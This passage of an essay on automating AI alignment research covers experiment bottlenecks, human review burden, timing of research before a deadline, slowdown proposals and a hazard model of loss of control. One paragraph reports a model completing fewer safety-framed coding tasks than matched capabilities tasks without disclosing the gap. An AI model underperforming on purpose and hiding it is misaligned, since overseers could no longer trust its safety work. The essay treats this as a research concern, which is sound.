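which is 3.2 when λ is 0.5 and 6.3 when λ is 0.2. The worse the crowding is, the more the company gains by switching. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because chips run models more efficiently at low speed.

This is a strong reply on coordination, because a hundred researchers have far fewer colleagues to keep up with than a thousand do. It is much weaker on the serial depth of experiments, since a model that thinks faster doesn't shorten another model's training run. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But Trammell's limit can apply even after AI has taken over every task, so automating tasks faster doesn't necessarily remove it.

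Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much the growth of AI capability depends on the generation time, which is the time AI systems take to produce an improved successor. Suppose every generation is twice as capable as the last. If each takes three months, capability rises 16-fold every year. If the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds six months, however many generations there are, so capability in the model becomes infinite within that time.

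If the generation time is fixed, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is. Ord doesn't expect infinite capability in practice, and thinks any period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when companies can no longer shorten the generation time. As long as each new generation requires a three-month training run, even a billion AI researchers can't produce more than four generations a year, though they can make each one better.

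### Choosing the next experiment

More copies can't always make up for worse judgement either. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out, the standard growth formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper replaces that formula with one in which research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do only a share α of them. An unlimited number of copies can then multiply research effort by at most

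(1 − α)^(−2.56)

using the paper's estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another. That is about 6 times if AI can do half of the tasks and 35 times if it can do three-quarters. Beyond that, the company needs a more capable model.

In the paper's simulations, AI progress kept accelerating without extra chips or people in 49% of cases. This required both enough copies and fast enough growth in the share of tasks they could do, and the number of copies was the tighter limit in 80% of cases. The model uses a constant λ and leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Its central estimate for growth in the number of copies is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, so a limit of the kind Trammell describes could easily change the result.

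*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of the value of better judgement by testing how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results once it has been given a problem. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run had one chip and up to 40 hours of computing time, and could do only one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard.

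The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' score in about 17 hours of computing time instead of 40, which is 2.3 times less (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Recent improvement has therefore been more in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good their final results are.

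Jaffe and Sherburn point out that saving time is different from adding chips. A longer run lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. Better judgement can therefore shorten the chain. If the multiplier of 2.3 applied to the lie-detection agenda, the three years of waiting for experiments would fall to 1.3. If the researchers also thought ten times as fast, the whole chain would take 1.6 years instead of six.

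That estimate is optimistic, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. TasteVal also doesn't measure how well a model chooses which problem to work on. Good judgement can't shorten a year-long test of the detector in use, either.

### The time people need to check

If AI systems do the research this quickly, people may become the slowest part of the process. If people take a month to check each of the five results in the lie-detection chain before the agents can start the next task, review adds five months to the 1.6 years. If the agents later become fast enough to do all five tasks in five weeks, the project still takes more than six months, most of it review. The agents could start the next task while people check the last one, but they would have to redo their work whenever the reviewers found a serious error.

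Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents produced more results in a few weeks than they could review, say the bottleneck in their research moved from producing results to checking them. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A scientist who spends a quarter of the saved time on checking still keeps three-quarters of it, so checking hasn't cancelled the benefit. Checking may take longer when the agents do work that the scientist couldn't have done alone.

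Mathematicians have reduced this burden by having computers check proofs. In Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the model wrote about 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take a person about 1,550 hours, most of a working year. Nobody had to read them all, because mathematicians condensed the argument, reviewers focused on specific gaps, and a proof checker verified every step.

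People still have to review a proof after a computer has checked it. In September 2026, OpenAI took less than five days to produce a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Later that month, outside mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report. Part of their job was to confirm that the statement the computer had checked was the one mathematicians cared about, which a proof checker can't do because it requires knowing what the original question meant.

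Liang offers a formula for the human effort that remains when AI agents do most of the work. If a project involves E decisions, the effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where ν (nu) is the share of decisions that are new to the agent, so that a person has to say what is wanted. The other terms are the average cost per decision of verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work. In one simulation with ν at 30%, a more capable agent lowered human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36. The same people could then direct 2.3 times as much work, but doubling the project would still double the time they spent on it.

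Liang assumes this proportionality and names ways it could fail. Automatic tests can make verification take almost no human effort. An agent that learned during a project could gradually reduce the share of decisions that are new to it. Human effort would then grow only with the logarithm of the project's size, so a project with 10,000 decisions would take a third more of people's time than one with 1,000.

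ν also falls as models improve. Choosing experiments used to require an expert, but on TasteVal's tasks, which have clear scores, the best model now chooses them more efficiently than the experts did. Verification is likely to remain the harder problem in research without such scores.

### Handing over alignment research

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures could tell within about half an hour whether a method had helped. A reliable score makes it possible to train a model for the task, pick the best of a thousand attempts and notice when an agent has done poor work. On a conceptual question, such as what counts as a lie of omission, each of these requires human judgement. If a thousand agents each propose a definition and an expert needs an hour to assess one, assessing them all takes about half a working year. AI reviewers could shorten the list, but copies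 of the same model may all overlook the same mistake.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that conceptual alignment research will be harder to automate than experimental work because it is harder to evaluate. Experiments and formal proofs give people some independent way to check an answer. Without them, people have to rely on experts, who often disagree about which conceptual work is good. Carlsmith hopes that automating the experimental work first will help, because better methods for understanding and supervising AI systems would also make it easier to judge whether to trust their conceptual work.

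Debate theory gives some reason to hope that a large supply of AI researchers could shorten the calendar. Once theorists had stated their problem precisely, outsiders could find and fix an error in a published definition, and AI agents could probably do the same. But a correct proof can still depend on a false assumption about human judges. Testing that assumption takes experiments with people, and deciding how much error is acceptable isn't a mathematical question.

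Models also may not always perform as well as they can on this work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that its output did not disclose the worse performance. A similar drop could easily go unnoticed in work that nobody can grade.

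These difficulties matter more if the rest of AI research speeds up. Ord expects self-improving AI to advance faster than safety research, a company's own deliberations and society's ability to respond. Much capabilities research produces results that are easy to score, so companies can use large numbers of fast agents for it straight away. If those agents made conceptual alignment work three times as fast but capabilities research ten times as fast, the alignment work would still fall further behind.

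For the lie detector, suppose people need a year to agree on what counts as a lie of omission, and nobody can start the first of the five tasks until they have. If AI systems have cut the rest of the chain to 1.6 years, the whole agenda takes 2.6 years. More or faster agents can't bring it below a year unless they help people reach agreement. They might do this by searching for cases where a draft definition gives an absurd result. A person can judge each case in a few minutes, even if nobody can yet write a test for the whole definition.

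## Dividing effort when the deadline is near

People who fund or run alignment research have to decide which work to prioritize until AI systems can take over much of it. Suppose an agenda has to finish within six years, because by then companies will have built systems that nobody can control without its results. The agenda has a chain of dependent tasks that takes five years, and 40 researcher-years of separate work that people can do in any order. After year four, AI systems supply 100 researcher-years of work a year and double the speed of progress through the chain.

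The separate work can wait. AI systems would need about five months for it and would finish at year 4.4. Ten people who started today would finish at year four, so their four years of work would save only about five months.

Researchers can't put off the chain as long. If they start it now, they will have one year of work left when the AI systems arrive at year four, and at double speed they will finish at year 4.5. If they wait until year four to start, the chain will take two and a half years at double speed and end at year 6.5, half a year too late.

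Let k be the factor by which AI speeds up the chain. A chain started at year x gets 4 − x years of progress before the AI systems arrive and 2k years of progress in the last two. It finishes in time if

(4 − x) + 2k ≥ 5

| Speed of the chain with AI | Latest safe start | End if started now | End if started at year four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
| 1.5 times | Year 2 | Year 4.7 | Year 7.3 |
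| 2 times | Year 3 | Year 4.5 | Year 6.5 |
| 2.5 times | Year 4 | Year 4.4 | Year 6 |

If AI speeds up the chain at least 2.5-fold, both kinds of work can wait until year four. But a chain that starts at the last safe moment leaves no time to repeat steps that fail. At double speed, eight years of dependent tasks fit into the six years, so a five-year chain started today leaves three years for repeating failed steps. In the lie-detection agenda, one extra round of testing, diagnosis and repair takes all three. Each year of waiting removes one of these spare years.

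Bad forecasts also harm the chain more than the separate work. If the AI systems arrive a year late, a chain started today still ends at year five, but one started at year three ends at year 6.5. The separate work would finish by year 5.4. If the AI systems arrive on time but supply only a fifth of the forecast labour, the separate work still finishes by year six. The deadline could move too, since AI systems that speed up alignment research will probably speed up capabilities research. If the deadline comes one year after the AI systems arrive instead of two, researchers have to start the chain by year one.

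### Early work and late work

The argument for starting long chains first is that lost years can't be recovered later, but a funder may start the wrong chain. Ord (2014) called this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone who spends a decade making AI safer may learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

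Ord also described kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens, and people who learn a skill early can use it for longer. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. His last reason for starting early was that some research has to happen in sequence, but he was less certain about this than about the others. The business examples he knew of seemed to involve a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how many years ahead a research effort needs to begin.

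Ord was planning for several decades. In a survey he cited, the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A shorter deadline weakens the case for recruiting, because a movement that grows by 25% a year becomes 265 times as large in 25 years but only 2.4 times as large in four. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when researchers can already study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Both changes favour more direct research now, especially on long chains.

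If AI will double the speed of the chain, a funder can spend up to three years finding out which chain matters, but will then have no spare time. A chain often needs only a few people at first, so it may be better to start three candidate chains and drop two later.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, favours early work more generally, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. The last two reasons favour preparing for dangers that may come soon. Suppose dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving when only 100 researchers have worked on the problem, and an 80% chance of arriving later, when 1,000 have. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, one more researcher adds ten times as much in the early case. Preparing for the early case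 is then worth 2.5 times as much, although it is a quarter as likely. Cotton-Barratt concludes that people may put too little effort into scenarios where AI comes soon, because there will be no time to deal with them later.

That conclusion depends on how much an extra researcher can achieve before an early deadline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both the probability of each scenario and the impact people could have in it. If the deadline is three years away, an extra researcher may achieve nothing on a five-year chain but could finish several short projects. It therefore makes more sense to prepare for an early deadline with short projects and for a later one with long chains.

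A funder who can't tell which deadline to expect needs some of each. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that the evidence can't establish when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work among themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that philanthropists should probably spend more now.

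### Chains that can't finish in time

If the chain takes ten years instead of five, it ends at year seven even if researchers start today. The argument for dropping the chain is that the same people could produce something useful before year six. This argument is most convincing when a partial result has no value, as when a safety method can't be used until its last component works.

But someone else may be able to finish the chain. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people could direct future AI systems towards even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study.

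In the example, four years of human work on the ten-year chain leave six years of work for the AI systems. To finish by year six, they need a threefold speedup, compared with fivefold if nobody had started. For a 30-year chain, the same head start only lowers the necessary speedup from 15-fold to 13-fold. A head start therefore helps most when a chain is slightly too long to finish by the deadline. For very long chains, the main benefit would be a better choice of direction, which is harder to measure.

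Handing over an agenda also requires somebody to take it up. In a reply to the essay, Lucas Teixeira argued that AI companies would devote more of their computing power to their own research than to their customers' research, so someone with a half-finished agenda would have to persuade a company's leaders that it was worth pursuing. He added that finishing sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives even sooner, so this work would have to speed up more than capabilities research does.

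The deadline may also be later than expected. If there is a 30% chance that it falls after year seven, the ten-year chain has up to a 30% chance of finishing in time. Researchers should drop the chain only if their next-best project is worth more than the value of an unfinished chain plus 30% of the value of a finished one.

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* applies this reasoning to the extreme case of someone who believes that catastrophe is likely soon and that no short project could make it less likely. That person should work on long projects, even ones that will probably never be finished, because short ones are assumed to achieve nothing. The logic is sound, but it depends on a strong assumption. Anthropic's two-day searches for ways to reduce ten alignment failures suggest that short projects can achieve something, though they may not help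 with much more capable systems.

### Preparing work for AI researchers

AI systems can do the 40 researcher-years of separate work in five months only if someone has already defined it. Suppose people need a year to define the problems and build reliable tests. If they begin when the AI systems arrive, the separate work ends at year 5.4 instead of 4.4. If they need two years, it ends at year 6.4, which is too late. So even if the separate work is left to the AI systems, the preparation has to start before they arrive.

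Good preparation can shorten a chain of dependent steps by turning part of it into separate problems, as UK AISI tried to do for debate. It may also help alignment research keep pace with capabilities research, which is easier to score. If AI systems automate capabilities research first, alignment will need a larger share of people and chips to keep up.

The drawback is that people may prepare the wrong problems. If a thousand agents are given a score that measures the wrong thing, they will quickly produce irrelevant solutions. The AI systems of year four may also write better tests and software in a week than people could in the preceding years. Some tools would help capabilities researchers just as much, which could bring the deadline closer.

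It therefore makes sense to start now on the work that AI systems will be least able to speed up. People could agree on what counts as a lie of omission, or begin collecting data for a study that has to run for three years. They could also practise checking AI systems' work to find out how many reviewers they will need. Writing software that a future model could produce in an afternoon is less urgent.

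### Slowing AI development

Governments and companies could instead postpone the deadline. With one extra year, researchers could finish the five-year chain even if they started it in year four. A slowdown helps every agenda, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so nobody has to guess which chain matters.

An extra year is worth more after the AI systems arrive. A slowdown that adds a year before then allows one more year of dependent tasks, while a year added afterwards allows two years' worth, plus another 100 researcher-years of separate work. With that later year, the ten-year chain would finish exactly on time.

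The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, makes a similar argument for gaining time late. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four possible rules for American companies:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (for example, 70%) and for published safety research (25%);
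- a ban on using models for AI research until about nine months after they finish training;
- a limit on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would estimate.

The group considers the risk limit the best option if regulators can make it work. Fixed shares of computing power would add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the models can help more with alignment. But a risk limit depends on assessors who can estimate the danger accurately while companies press them for lower numbers.

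Dario Amodei also thinks the value of extra time depends on the available models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks today's models can teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan would first give outside evaluators the same access to AI companies that employees have. Democratic countries would then agree on limits and try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

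In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company trains four generations of models a year, 14-day waits would add at most eight weeks to those four generations, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 8 to 12 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models can continue the research during each wait.

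Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is very little for a chain of dependent research steps that takes five years. Gaining years would take an agreement among competitors, since a company acting alone can realistically delay only by weeks.

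The main objection to a longer slowdown is that rivals might not join it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Others doubt that a slowdown has been shown to be necessary. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds it unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how severe the risks will be, and recommends deciding in advance which signs of danger would justify a slowdown. In July 2026, according to the policy research group IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, a position compatible with that recommendation.

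### How much protection a month can buy

Slowing down helps only if researchers use the time to reduce the danger, and nobody has measured how quickly they can. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to find out what regulators could promise despite this uncertainty. The model covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research.

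The model describes danger as a hazard, the rate at which an irreversible loss of control might occur. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−S). Each addition of about 0.69 to S therefore halves the hazard. If s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, S grows each month by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05))

When safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power, a month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Giving it all the computing power, 20 times as much, makes research only 2.7 times as fast, so each halving of the hazard still takes 2.9 months.

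Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. Gan's regulator sets a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or a chance of just under 5%. To meet it, the hazard has to fall 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings and at least 17.2 months. The regulator also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival country can't take the lead. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so the whole process can take at most 30.

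Thirty months is more than 17.2, but the company can't spend all its computing power on safety and build better models at the same time. Gan proposes doing only safety research for a year, then developing the models on the original schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capabilities research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75% at full speed to 2%. If safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the plan still satisfies both promises, but the risk is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If research is less than 57% as productive, no plan can satisfy both promises.

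Most of these numbers are judgements. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of permissible delay come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures as an example. It also guessed that a limit on risk could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a one-year pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. Gan also assumed that computing power has diminishing returns and that progress depends on safety's share of the chips rather than their number. If more chips made safety research faster even at the same share, the 17.2-month figure would be too high.

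In Gan's model, with these assumptions, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the very beginning, when waiting is relatively safe and the knowledge can protect every later AI model. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete along the way, the best time to pause is just after the ninth month. Smarter AI assistants alone therefore don't justify the AI Futures Project's preference for gaining time late. That preference is more convincing if lessons from weak models don't carry over to strong ones.

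Slowing down can increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a company that develops its models more slowly spends longer operating each dangerous one. In that case, setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

At the rates in this scenario, Anthropic's six-week delay would remove about 11% of later hazard if safety got its usual share of computing power, or 28% if the company put everything into safety. These figures are rough because the scenario begins with more capable AI than today's, but they suggest that a funder would learn a lot from measuring how much a month of safety research reduces failures in later models. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the level Gan assumes, the cheapest plan would cost customers 4.1% of the value of five years of services instead of 13%.

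### How many teams to put on one agenda

A funder who has chosen an agenda still has to decide how many teams to support. That decision should depend on how much the additional teams contribute, not on average output. Suppose five teams produce ten different results a year and ten teams produce 14. The ten teams average 1.4 results each, but the last five added only 0.8 each. If those five could have produced one result each on another agenda, they should have worked on that agenda instead.

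The risk of duplication sets one limit. Suppose an agenda has ten open questions that don't depend on each other, and each team chooses one at random. If n teams are already working, a new team has a 0.9^n chance of choosing a question that nobody else has taken. Suppose it also costs each existing team 1% of its output in meetings and shared equipment. If an undisturbed team's output is 1, the new team adds

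0.9^n − 0.01n

The sixth team adds 0.54 and the seventh 0.47. If a team would add 0.5 to another agenda, the funder should stop at six.

Assigning each team a different question raises the limit to ten teams, because the tenth still adds 0.91. The assignment should probably leave the method open, since vague directions worked better than detailed instructions for Anthropic's nine agents. The funder also has to refuse the eleventh team, because competing teams keep entering even when another team would add too little to justify its cost.

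Few agendas begin with ten questions ready to work on, so it is safer to start with one or two teams and add more when written questions outnumber teams. After each doubling, the funder can count the distinct results. In the example with five and ten teams, doubling raised output by 40%, so each new team added 40% as much as an old one. Another doubling is worthwhile only if the new teams would still add more here than elsewhere. People need months to join an agenda, so this growth has to begin well before the deadline. With AI researchers, a laboratory could run ten agents for a day, then twenty, and stop adding more when the extra ones no longer help.

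It may be worth assigning several teams to a difficult step in the longest chain, even if only one succeeds. Suppose the step takes a year and each approach has a 50% chance of working. With three spare years, one team can try up to four approaches in turn and has a 94% chance of success. With no spare time, four teams must work at once to have the same chance. Starting a chain early therefore reduces the number of teams it needs.

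It can be worth having a second team check the first team's result if many later tasks depend on it. Suppose the first year of the five-year chain produces a result with a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If nobody notices the error until the end, researchers have to repeat all five years. If a second team spends the next six months checking the result and finds the error, they could start again after a year and a half. A check that detects three-quarters of such errors saves about half a year of serial time on average, which is well worth a small team's effort. The second team should use a different method or different data. If no later task depends on the result, the second team would usually do more good on a new question.
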